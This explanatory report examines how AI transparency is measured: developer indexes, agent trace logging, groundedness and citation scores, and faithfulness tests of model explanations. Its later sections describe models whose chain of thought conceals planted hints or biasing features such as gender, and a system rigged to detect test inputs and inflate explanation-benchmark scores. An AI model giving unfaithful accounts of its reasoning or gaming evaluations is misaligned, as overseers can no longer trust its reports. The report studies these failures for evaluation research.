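Mistral's 37-point drop has more than one possible cause. In 2024 the company wrote its own report and got credit for a model whose weights anyone could download. In 2025 the index team wrote the report, and the model was closed. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while the others averaged 25. One reason for the gap is that companies can include previously unpublished facts. Another may be that secretive companies don't volunteer. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the web page for this edition, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write their own reports, down from 74% the year before.

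Meta's fall in score is harder to dismiss, because the company wrote its own report both times and published no technical report for Llama 4, the model scored in 2025.

### What the total leaves out

Every indicator is worth one point, so disclosing the cost of a model counts as much as disclosing an evaluation of its risks. Other weightings are possible. Wan and colleagues also publish each company's average over 15 of the larger subject areas, with each area counting equally. On that measure Anthropic rises from 46 to 52 and Meta from 31 to 37, but the ranking barely changes: Amazon overtakes Google, Meta overtakes DeepSeek, and the tie at the bottom breaks.

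Ranking developers on particular subjects can still give a very different order from ranking them by total score. Writer's total is about twice OpenAI's, but OpenAI discloses more about risks and safeguards. A buyer who cares mainly about those two subjects would do better to ignore the total.

A more basic problem is that developers earn points for making a statement, whether or not it is true. Besides IBM's own staff, its report names only its subsidiary Red Hat and an auditor as having access to the training data, so the scorers could not check the figure of 12 trillion tokens. The figure is probably right, since IBM has little to gain by inventing it.

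Nor does a point for disclosing risks depend on how bad the risks are. IBM published scores for seven kinds of harm, on a scale where higher is better, and its lowest was 0.81, for leaks of personal information. A score of 0.2 would have earned the same point. This makes it a stretch to cite the total as evidence of good conduct in general, which is how it appears in IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*. The 95 is evidence that IBM is unusually open about its models. In the same way, xAI's 14 doesn't show that its model is dangerous, only that outsiders have little to go on. (Wan and colleagues declare that the Stanford centres behind the index have partnerships with IBM and Google, and state that these did not affect the scoring.)

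Even a true and relevant disclosure may not help anyone understand the system. The purchasing officer in the supplier check learns nothing about fire-test certificates from the number of training tokens. To measure understanding, researchers would have to give the documents to people like her and see whether they could answer practical questions, such as whether the vendor may replace the model without notice. The index team tightened its rules to exclude useless answers, but its own members decided what counts as useful. The team also noticed that nearly all of IBM's answers followed the format of the sample answers the team had supplied. This makes reports easier to compare, but it also suggests that companies write them for the scorers.

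Some companies defend their secrecy. Google, for example, says that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. Wan and colleagues acknowledge real trade-offs, but point out that eight companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models from theft without any obvious loss of security. They also see IBM's full marks upstream as a sign that the market doesn't prevent openness. But IBM probably had fewer valuable secrets to protect than the companies with the largest models, since it estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build.

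### Renting several closed models

Suppose the manufacturer runs its planner and writer on a model from OpenAI, its researcher on one from Google and its checker on one from Anthropic. The three companies scored 35, 41 and 46. Averaging these scores wouldn't measure the pipeline's transparency, because Anthropic's openness about its safeguards can't fill a gap in what OpenAI discloses about its own model.

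Individual indicators are more useful. The engineers need to know how each vendor numbers and retires its models, because an unannounced change could invalidate all their testing. Six of the 13 companies don't disclose this, but the manufacturer's three vendors do. Google's privacy policy doesn't specify whether deleted user data is also removed from the training data, so the engineers might want to ask about that before sending Google confidential supplier names.

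They would also have to check that the answers still apply. The index covers each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as o3 or Gemini 2.5, and a pipeline built in late 2026 will probably use a successor.

Switching to models with downloadable weights would only partly help. The five companies with open flagship models averaged 50 and the eight with closed ones averaged 35, but three of the open group, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, score poorly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. The manufacturer could run tests on such a model that it couldn't run on a closed one, but it still wouldn't know what data the model was trained on.

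### What agent developers disclose

The Transparency Index covers models, which are only part of a pipeline. The nearest equivalent for finished agent products began with *The AI Agent Index* by Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), which found plenty of public information about what agents could do but little about their safety. Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, with 45 fields for each and no total score. It distinguishes "none found", where the researchers could find no public information, from "none", where they confirmed that something doesn't exist, whereas a zero in the Transparency Index can mean either.

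Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no information for 135 of those entries. For 25 of the agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields.

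Agents that automate work inside companies, the type most like the supplier check, had the worst record, with 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat products. The top three companies in the Transparency Index all sell mainly to businesses, but that index measures different things and mostly covers different companies. Vendors of workplace agents tend to publish certificates for data security and legal compliance, which don't show how the agent behaves. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the methods nor the results.

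Nearly all of the 30 agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a vendor can easily point customers to the model developer's documents. Staufer and colleagues warn that this may give buyers false assurance, because much of what makes an agent safe or unsafe comes from its planning, tools and memory. The supplier check has a weakness of this kind, because its writer and checker never see the original web pages. The purchasing officer could not learn this from any document by OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The manufacturer designed the pipeline, so it has to document the weakness itself and keep traces of the runs.

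An empty field doesn't prove that a developer did no testing, since the researchers used only public information and few companies sent substantive corrections. Voluntary commitments and recent laws also increasingly favour private disclosure, according to Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices*, which reviews how 13 organisations document the impact of their models. A large customer can sometimes get test results under a confidentiality agreement, and although these may be the most useful disclosure it receives, they would not raise the vendor's public score.

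## Scoring the record of a run

A vendor's documents describe a model in general, so they don't explain why the purchasing officer's pipeline approved one particular battery pack. For that she needs the trace, which should let an outsider work out what happened at each step and where each claim in the final report came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the steps and the sources of the claims as two views of a run that can't replace each other. Two runs can reach the same claims from the same sources by different routes. Even a record of every step doesn't show that the evidence was good, because a web page can change an agent's decision without justifying it.

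### How software records a run

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for following a request through all the programs that handle it. Engineers used it for ordinary web services first, and developers of agent tools, such as the auditing engine described in *A²E* (2026), have adopted its format. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, the basic unit is the span, which is one piece of work with a start and an end. In the supplier check, the spans of a short run might look like this:

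```
supplier check
├─ planner
│   └─ model call
├─ researcher
│   ├─ model call
│   ├─ web search
│   ├─ open page
│   └─ model call
├─ writer
│   └─ model call
└─ checker
    └─ model call
```

Software can draw this tree because every span stores the trace's ID, its own ID and the ID of its parent, the larger piece of work it belongs to. Only the top span has no parent. Each span also has a name, start and end times, a status, and attributes such as the name of the tool. The default status means only that the operation finished without an error, so a search that returns the wrong certificate has the same status as one that returns the right one.

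Trees from real runs are bigger. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports that a typical run has tens to a few hundred spans, and that a representative run of a database assistant has 64.

### What traces leave out

In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence. They compared logging methods by ten criteria, including whether a method captures messages between agents, the inputs and results of each operation, and the permissions an agent had, all of which can be missing from a long log.

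The text of the model calls may be the most common gap in the record of a run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists the requested model's name as a standard field to record whenever it is available, but makes the system instructions and chat history "opt-in", so software leaves them out unless someone switches them on. With the default settings, a trace could show that the writer made a four-second model call with 2,100 tokens of input, but not what those tokens were.

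Full traces can contain passwords, personal data and confidential documents, so some developers limit what they store. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can store a preview of the prompt, or a hash, which is a short code computed from the text. An investigator can use the hash to check whether a saved copy matches the original, but can't recover the text from it if nobody saved a copy.

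Messages between agents are also easy to miss. *When Agentic Executions Fail* argues that a useful trace must include them, the identity of each agent, and the decisions of any guardrails (software that blocks forbidden actions). The fault-injection tool records sending and receiving as separate spans, which should make a lost message visible.

In the tree above, the researcher and the writer both sit under the top span, with no direct link between them. An investigator can see that one ran after the other, but not that the writer's report relied on the researcher's notes. OpenTelemetry lets developers add explicit links between spans, but these are optional.

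The standard is also still changing. OpenTelemetry labels the agent conventions "Development". Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in each of five releases up to May 2026, including one that renamed the field for the model's provider. A script that checks logs for the old name would report complete records as incomplete if they used the new one.

### Four measures without agreed definitions

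Wang, Zhang and colleagues name four measures that would together show how well a trace represents a run:

| Measure | Question | What to compare the trace with |
|---|---|---|
| Trace completeness | What share of the events and relations that occurred does the trace contain? | An exhaustive record of the same run |
| Provenance accuracy | Are the recorded relations the correct ones? | Relations that human annotators accept |
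| Dependency coverage | What share of the real dependencies between steps does the trace contain? | Reruns with one input removed at a time |
| Temporal consistency | Do the recorded times and periods of validity fit together? | Nothing outside the trace |

None of the four is ready to use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found no agreed definition of any of them, and no established way to build the correct answers to score against. They could have missed a definition, because they found the works by following citations from 15 starting points and had no second person check the coding. But Helmer and colleagues found no metrics for traceability either.

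Trace completeness looks like the simplest of the four. If *A* is the set of everything that happened and *R* is the set of everything in the trace, then

*completeness = |R ∩ A| / |A|*

Nobody knows *A*, because a search that the software failed to record leaves no sign in the trace. The engineers in the earlier example, who found log entries for 98% of tool calls, must have had an independent list of those calls. They might have used the search company's bill, but a page that the researcher reopened from a local copy wouldn't appear there either.

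The practical way to score a pipeline's ordinary trace is to run the pipeline in a test environment that records everything and compare the trace with that record. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) describes a program that can capture most of such a record. It sits between the agents and the model and copies every request and response, as well as the tool interactions that follow, without any change to the agents. The resulting score applies to the test runs and may not hold in live use, where a crash can stop the logging along with the agent, and investigators most want to see the runs that crashed.

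Dependency coverage also needs experiments, because a log can record that the writer received a note, but not whether the report would have been different without it. To find out, engineers have to remove the note, run the writer again and compare the reports. Wang, Zhang and colleagues consider this the most tractable of the three measures that need outside evidence, requiring one rerun per possible dependency. That estimate is optimistic for language models, whose output varies even when the input is the same. If engineers tested twelve notes and used ten runs of each version to average out the variation, they would need 130 runs, including ten with nothing removed. Even then, if two notes give the same expiry date, removing only one of them changes nothing, so both look irrelevant.

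Provenance accuracy is harder still to define, since reasonable people draw different graphs of the same run. One annotator might say the researcher opened a page because of the search result, and another might say it was because the planner had asked about certificates. Scoring a trace against one official graph would partly measure how far the annotators agree. The survey suggests three alternatives without choosing between them: accept any graph from an agreed set, score each relation separately and give less weight to disputed ones, or keep only the relations needed to explain the output. Whichever one the field adopts, the level of agreement between annotators limits how high a meaningful score can go.

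The survey also recommends reporting different kinds of relation separately. For example, the software records that the writer received note 1, the writer cites note 1 as its source, and someone later judges whether note 1 supports the claim. A single accuracy figure would mix opinions with facts that anyone can check in the log.

Engineers can score temporal consistency from the trace alone, most naturally by counting violations, such as a report that relies on a certificate after the researcher has marked it as withdrawn. These checks can catch real mistakes, such as one in the example trace in OpenTelemetry's documentation, where a span ends four hours after its parent, almost certainly because of a typo. But some tasks legitimately outlast the step that started them, so engineers first have to decide when this counts as a violation.

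A trace could score well on all four measures and still be false. The systems in the survey, as described, write to logs that their operators could later edit, cut or reorder. This hardly matters to engineers debugging their own pipeline, but it matters to an outside auditor. Digital signatures can show that nobody has changed a record since the software wrote it, but not that a judgment stored in it is correct.

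The survey recommends that companies wanting auditable agents log each step and spend their money on being able to rerun those steps and on careful human annotation. Logging every token costs more and doesn't show what influenced a decision or whether the evidence supported it.

### Checking claims against their sources

Measures of where claims came from are much better established, because researchers developed them for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The most common is groundedness:

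*groundedness = supported claims / all claims*

An LLM judge usually does the counting, and the answer doesn't have to cite anything. Two further measures deal with citations. Citation recall is the share of claims that are fully supported by the sources cited for them. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support the claim they belong to. (The exact rules vary between benchmarks.)

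Suppose the officer asks about a battery pack called the BX-40, and the researcher passes three notes to the writer. Note 1 describes a fire-test certificate for the BX-40, valid until March 2028. Note 2 records that the laboratory holds an accreditation. Note 3 is a company profile that mentions a factory in Gdańsk. The writer's draft makes five claims:

| Claim | Do the notes support it? | Notes cited | Do the cited notes support it? |
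|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory fire-tested the BX-40 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| The laboratory is accredited | Yes | 1 | No, note 2 does |
| The certificate is valid until March 2028 | Yes | 1, 3 | Yes, but only note 1 helps |
| Nobody has ever recalled the pack | No | 3 | No |
| The supplier has a factory in Gdańsk | Yes | 3 | Yes |

Groundedness is 4/5, or 80%. Citation recall is 3/5, or 60%, because the claim about accreditation is supported by the notes but cites the wrong one. Three of the draft's six citations are useful, so citation precision is 50%.

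The checker returns the draft. The writer deletes the claim about recalls and corrects the citations, and all three scores rise to 100%. The report concludes that the supplier meets the safety rule.

The certificate was for a different pack, the BX-45. The researcher had opened the wrong page and put the BX-40's number in its note. The scoring software compared the report only with the notes, so it could not detect the error. The saved web pages support only the claims about the accreditation and the factory, so groundedness measured against them falls to 50%. Anyone who publishes a groundedness score should state what counted as the source. Checking against the pages may not be enough either, because if the supplier had posted a forged certificate for the BX-40, the report would score 100% against both the notes and the pages.

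Part of the gain in the example came from deleting a claim, which is an easy way for a writer to improve its score. Groundedness doesn't penalise omissions, so if the company profile had mentioned a fire at the factory and the writer had left it out, the score would still be 100%. The score also depends slightly on how the judge splits sentences. Counting "a factory" and "in Gdańsk" as two claims would have raised the draft's score from 4/5 to 5/6.

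### One score for three chatbots

These measures cover separate parts of transparency. *Recursive Knowledge Synthesis for Multi-LLM Systems* (Shigemura, 2025), released in January 2026, offers a single Transparency Score for a system of several language models. ChatGPT writes a text, Gemini checks its logic, and Microsoft's Copilot audits it for transparency and ethical problems. A human supervisor copies the text from one chat window to the next. There were 47 trials, all in October 2025, and each could last up to two hours.

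The score is the average of two ratings, one for explainability (*E*) and one for traceability (*T*):

*TS = (E + T) / 2*

The supervisor rates outputs using a rubric. An output scores 0.8 or more if it contains explicit reasoning steps, cited sources or justifications, and a statement of its ethical limitations. An output with minor gaps scores between 0.7 and 0.8, and one scores below 0.7 if its reasoning is opaque or it ignores ethical limitations. About 68% of trials scored 0.8 or more, 24% scored between 0.7 and 0.8, and 8% (about four trials) scored below 0.7.

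The 92% pass rate is some evidence that one reader, using one rubric, found most of the final texts well documented, but not of much more. The procedure itself tends to raise the pass rate, because it sends outputs that score below 0.7 back for revision, and the supervisor records the final score only at the end. The standard audit prompt also includes a request for corrections that would lift the draft over this threshold.

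The rubric defines levels for the combined score but not for *E* and *T* separately, so another rater wouldn't know how to assign either score. Averaging also lets a text with perfect explainability reach 0.7 with a traceability of only 0.4. Shigemura gives no evidence that texts just above the threshold are easier to audit than texts just below it.

The same person ran the system and gave all the ratings, so agreement between raters cannot be calculated. Shigemura acknowledges this and calls the work a pilot study. The free chatbots also changed without notice during the month, so the study cannot be repeated exactly.

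The paper then subtracts the transparency score from 1 and calls the result "bias", though this doesn't measure bias. It reports that the result stayed below 0.2 throughout, which can't be right if about a third of the trials scored under 0.8.

More fundamentally, a text scores higher on the rubric for containing reasoning steps and sources, even if the sources don't support it or the steps played no part in how the model reached its answer. Unfortunately, the rubric rates the finished text rather than the record of the run, which may be rather good because the supervisor reviewed and logged every transfer between chat windows. A more direct test would be to give that log to people who weren't there, ask them where particular claims came from, and measure how often they are right.

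### What builders want to see

Anyone who uses a single score also assumes that everyone wants the same thing from transparency. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people who had built multi-agent systems at one large technology organisation and used them in their own work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer or data scientist, and five had jobs such as product manager or designer. The researchers recorded nine hours of interviews, then spent seven weeks refining a set of codes for the themes that came up.

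The builders defined transparency differently. One took it to mean publishing the code and models so that others could reproduce the results. Another wanted the product to show clearly what it can't do. A third thought it was too early to offer transparency to users, and wanted developers to see the inner workings so they could fix bugs. Others asked for a diagram of how the agents communicate, an explanation of how the system arrived at an answer, or a tool that checks the output for bias. One participant wanted to know, at every moment, what information each agent has when it makes a decision.

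Naik and colleagues group these wishes by audience: developers, users, and the people responsible for compliance. The groups' needs can conflict. A developer may want all 200 spans of a run, which would overwhelm the purchasing officer, while a summary that suits her could leave out what an auditor needs.

The "catch-22" comes from a participant who thought that transparency was essential for long-term trust, but that early adopters cared more about seeing that the system works. Transparency becomes a requirement only once an organisation relies on the system. Another participant made a similar point about developers, who tend to think about transparency when something goes wrong.

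If the manufacturer leaves the opt-in fields switched off until the first bad approval, it will not have the prompt from the run it needs to investigate, and nobody can recover a prompt that the software never stored. This is a strong argument for storing the content from the start, with strict limits on who can read it and for how long.

The interviews covered thirteen people at one organisation, so they can't show how common each view is. They record what builders think about transparency and don't measure how transparent the builders' systems are. They are still a useful warning to anyone designing a score, because even colleagues at the same organisation would want it to measure different things.

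### The four dimensions of LLM-FACETS

Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-FACETS*, also start from the idea that transparency depends on the audience. Their open-source tool lets engineers, subject experts and compliance officers test a model's answers in a web browser. It doesn't produce a single transparency score. Instead, it sorts its metrics into four dimensions:

- Epistemic transparency is about the model's uncertainty. The tool colours each token by the probability the model gave it, for the providers that release those figures.
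- Factual transparency is about sources. It includes groundedness (which the tool calls "Faithfulness"), whether the answer addresses the question, and whether the retrieved text is relevant.
- Process transparency is about the evaluation itself. Several LLM judges score the same answer, and the tool shows how far they disagree.
- Baseline grounding consists of older formulas that compare an answer with a reference text and always give the same result for the same input.

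Separate scores avoid the problem with averages, but some of the four dimensions are much more relevant to transparency than others. Lucas and colleagues describe the last as a way to calibrate the others. Their tests show that the tool's versions of the older formulas match standard software to within 0.00001, which is good evidence that the code is correct, but not that word overlap measures transparency.

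Token probabilities can also mislead. A model may give a word a low probability because several synonyms would do, or a high one because it is copying a mistake from its prompt. In the supplier check, the writer could give every digit in "BX-40" a probability close to 1.

Even groundedness is easy to misread. By Lucas and colleagues' definition, a score of 0.6 means that three of five claims have support, but in one worked example they explain it as meaning that three of five lack support. The mistake affects none of their results, but a compliance officer who made it would count three unsupported claims instead of two.

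For a pipeline, the more serious limitation is that the tool's groundedness check covers only the question, retrieved text and answer it is given. The manufacturer could paste in the writer's notes and the finished report and get a score of 100% for the BX-40. To find the mistake, someone would also have to check the researcher's notes against the web pages, which is possible only if the trace contains them.

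## Testing whether an explanation matches what the model did

Even with a complete trace, the purchasing officer may not know why the writer approved a battery pack. She can ask the writer, and it will give a fluent answer, but she then needs a way to check whether the answer is true.

### Faithful, plausible and useful explanations

An explanation can be plausible, or convincing to people, without being faithful to what produced the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) compared models' explanations with human ones in *ERASER*, an early test suite for explanations. They point out that a match shows only plausibility, because the model may have reached the same answer in another way.

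Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a case where a model's explanation did not match its computation. Researchers who looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly with a kind of lookup table for "something near 36 plus something near 60". When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Most people would accept that explanation because it is how they would do the sum themselves.

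An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Suppose a model copies a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data, then justifies it with textbook medicine. The explanation is still useful because the doctor can check the textbook argument against the patient. But as Barez and colleagues note, it could hide systematic errors, since it doesn't help the doctor predict when copying will produce a wrong diagnosis.

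Plausibility, usefulness and faithfulness need different tests. Asking officers whether an explanation convinced them measures plausibility, and timing how long they take to spot a certificate for the wrong battery pack measures usefulness. Measuring faithfulness requires experiments on the model.

### Explanations that point to parts of the input

The oldest tests deal with attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) are still the usual starting points. LIME makes many copies of a text with different words missing, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple formula that gives every word a weight. SHAP, which is based on game theory, scores a word by the average change in the output when that word is added to a combination of the other words. A 20-word text has about a million combinations of words,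 so the software estimates the average from a sample.

Researchers have adapted LIME and SHAP to language models that classify text, for example as real or fake news. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the known weaknesses of these methods. LIME's weights may not add up to the model's output, and it can give a score to a word that isn't in the text. SHAP requires someone to decide how to represent a "missing" word to the model, and no choice is obviously right.

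DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for checking such scores. Let *x* be the input, *r* the words that the explanation picks out, and *p* the probability of the answer the model originally gave:

*comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)*

*sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)*

Comprehensiveness is how much the answer's probability falls when the chosen words are deleted, and sufficiency is how much it falls when only those words are kept. If those words drove the answer, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency should be low, although the name "sufficiency" suggests that a higher score is better.

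Suppose the writer runs on a model with published weights, so the engineers can read the probability of each verdict. As in the earlier example, the officer's request includes the phrase "our trusted supplier", and the writer gives the laboratory test as its reason for approving the pack.

| Text the writer receives | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.90 |
| Everything except the laboratory test | 0.84 |
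| Only the laboratory test | 0.35 |
| Everything except "our trusted supplier" | 0.40 |
| Only "our trusted supplier" | 0.75 |

For the laboratory test, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. For "our trusted supplier", they are 0.50 and 0.15. The phrase is the better explanation on both measures, although a purchasing officer would find the laboratory test more plausible.

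DeYoung and colleagues' own results show a similar pattern. One way to explain a model is to read its attention weights, the internal numbers that control how much each word counts when the model processes the others. On film reviews, attention matched the words people had marked much better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is a perfect match). But deleting the words LIME picked lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention did worse than chance on sufficiency. Keeping only the words picked by attention lowered confidence by 0.583, compared with 0.487 for random words.

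### Why deleting words is a crude test

A language model learns from whole sentences, so deleting words can leave it with unfamiliar text, such as "the supplier the BX-40 until March". Its confidence may then fall because the text is strange, not because the deleted words mattered. DeYoung and colleagues included randomly chosen words as a point of comparison, which helps. Retraining the model on texts with gaps would also make the gaps less strange, but retraining a large language model for each explanation is impractical.

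The strangeness of inputs with gaps also makes the measures easy to cheat. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) added a step that detects whether an input is complete or has gaps, so the system can behave differently under test. On a set of medical articles, this raised the comprehensiveness score of attention from 0.13 to 0.61, and that of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, without changing the model's accuracy. A vendor could therefore report a high score for explanations made of random words.

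The tester also has to choose how many words to delete. DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and averaged the results. They also describe a simpler version that deletes as many words as human annotators typically marked in that set of texts. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) objects that this number varies between sets, so their scores aren't comparable. The measures can also contradict each other. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the explanations that flip the model's decision after the fewest deletions can have the worst sufficiency.

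Both formulas need the probability of the answer, but the provider of a closed model may return only text. The engineers could estimate the probability by running the writer repeatedly and counting approvals. With 100 runs of each version, though, the standard error of the difference between 0.90 and 0.84 is about 0.05, so they couldn't distinguish that drop from random variation. Counting approvals works only because the verdict is one of three fixed options, but the rest of the report has no single answer whose probability they could track.

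### Scoring retrieved evidence from outside

Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Reasoning*, avoid probabilities altogether. Their software reads the trace of a finished run and scores each tool result, such as a web page or a database entry, for its influence on the answer. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score combines four signals:

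*S = 0.4A + 0.3M + 0.2P + 0.1D*

*A* is the similarity between the tool result and the final answer. *M* is the tool result's average similarity to the model's reasoning steps above it in the trace, and *P* is the share of those steps with a similarity over 0.30. *D* is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of reasoning steps above the tool result. If there are none, the formula becomes 0.8*A* + 0.2*D*. In one demonstration, a career adviser used a student's social media profile that had an *A* of 0.68 and no reasoning steps above it, so its score was 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.74.

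The Amazon Web Services team tested the ranking by removing sources and running the agent again in three invented scenarios, about a career, an investment and a trip. The new answer's similarity to the original was 0.72 to 0.78 without the top-ranked source and 0.89 to 0.93 without the bottom-ranked one. In the career scenario, the recommendation changed from policy analyst to data scientist when the team removed the social media profile.

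This evidence is encouraging but thin, since it comes from six removals with one older model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The check also resembles the scoring it is meant to test, because a source whose content fills the answer will score highly, and an answer written without it will naturally read differently. The size of the scores also means little. In the investment scenario, the four sources scored between 0.66 and 0.70, yet removing the highest-scoring source changed the answer far more than removing the lowest-scoring one. Anbalagan and colleagues warn that the scores are not causal, and that a score of 0.70 doesn't mean a source contributed 70% of the answer.

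They argue that an outside calculation is more trustworthy than asking the model, partly because the same trace always gives the same scores. That supports the measure's reliability but not its validity. In the supplier check, the ranking might well put the certificate page first, and the officer might then open it and discover that the certificate belongs to another battery pack. But the ranking would never include the phrase "our trusted supplier", because it came from her request and not from a tool.

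Of the 50 people who tried the prototype, 46 gave it a thumbs-up when asked whether the ranking helped them "understand and trust" the recommendation. Nobody tried a version without the ranking. The result suggests that people like the feature, but it isn't evidence about whether the ranking is faithful to what the model did.

### Planting a hint in the question

Attribution identifies words, but people usually want reasons. Many language models now write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer, but this text may not accurately describe how the model decided. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument depended on the reasoning being accurate. The same was true of 14 of 35 papers on medical AI.

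The most common way to test such reasoning is to plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep the cases where the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Count the share of those cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

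Turpin and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in 2023. In one version, according to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team rearranged the options in the example questions so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

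In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They put six types of hint in questions from two standard exams, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). Barez and colleagues report that Claude acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports under 20% for the same study. The lower figure is probably for particular types of hint, and the higher ones are probably averages. Chua and Evans used their own hints and got 59% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained to reason at length.

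The hint test is popular because researchers add the hint themselves, so they know one real cause of the answer. It also needs only text, so it works on closed models that show their reasoning. Its main limitation is that it covers a single cause. As Barez and colleagues say, a low rate is a sign of unfaithful reasoning, but a high rate doesn't show that the model mentions everything else that mattered. Some of the switches in step 3 may also be random, which researchers can check by repeating the original question to see how stable the answer is.

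### Damaging the reasoning and changing the facts

Other tests keep the question the same and change or remove the model's reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises several that Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023. One has the model answer without any reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning. Another inserts a mistake into the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes, as it should if the model follows its reasoning. A third rewords the reasoning without altering its meaning, which should not change the answer.

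The first two tests examine different things. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* points out that removing steps shows whether the model needs its reasoning, while inserting errors shows whether wrong reasoning constrains what comes next. A model could fail the second test for a good reason, namely that it noticed the mistake and ignored it. (An honest model would say so. Barez and colleagues cite cases where a model calculates one side of a triangle as 16, then later uses the correct value of 13 without comment.)

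Removing a step from a model's reasoning doesn't always reveal whether the model used it. If someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", a model will still give 12 as the square root of 144, because it can get there in several ways. The step wasn't necessary, but the model may still have used it the first time. Edited reasoning, like a text with missing words, can also be unlike anything the model would write, so a changed answer may come from this strangeness rather than from the missing step. Barez and colleagues regard separating the two effects as an open problem.

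These tests also tend to produce a single result for the whole text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) criticises them for not examining what each step does. A model might write thirty steps and depend on only two, and the reader could not tell which.

Counterfactual tests change a fact in the input and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies it should. The hint test is a special case. Researchers can also change details that the explanation should have mentioned if they affected the answer. For example, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* notes that a job applicant's gender and ethnicity affect how a reasoning model rates a CV, although its explanation doesn't mention them.

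This kind of test suits the supplier check. If the writer explains that it approved the pack because the certificate is valid until March 2028, the engineers can change the date in the notes to March 2024, which should change the verdict. They can also change the factory's location in the notes from Gdańsk to Porto, which should not affect it. The edited notes still read like ordinary notes, so the model isn't reacting to broken text. The engineers have to think of the right facts to change, and they would need to run each version several times.

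### One set of reasoning texts, three scores

The hint test ends with somebody deciding whether the reasoning "acknowledges" the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how much depends on that decision. The study gave 12 models with downloadable weights 498 exam questions and five types of hint, and collected 10,276 cases where the answer switched to the hinted one. Three classifiers then labelled every case as faithful or unfaithful:

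- A word search looked for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested". It labelled 74.4% of the cases faithful.
- A combined method started with the same search and passed the cases without a match to a panel of three language models, which voted. It labelled 82.6% faithful.
- Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. It labelled 69.7% faithful.

The choice of classifier affected some models much more than others. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the combined method, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth under the combined method to third under Sonnet. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.67, but with only 12 models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.90. DeepSeek-R1 got 94.8% under the combined method and 74.8% under Sonnet, compared with 39% and 59% in earlier studies.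 Those studies used different questions or versions of the model, so the classifier may not explain the whole spread.

The gap between the two methods that use language models also depends heavily on the type of hint:

| Type of hint | Cases | Faithful, combined method | Faithful, Sonnet | Faithful by combined method only | Faithful by Sonnet only | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone suggests the answer (sycophancy) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
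| The model supposedly gave it before (consistency) | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
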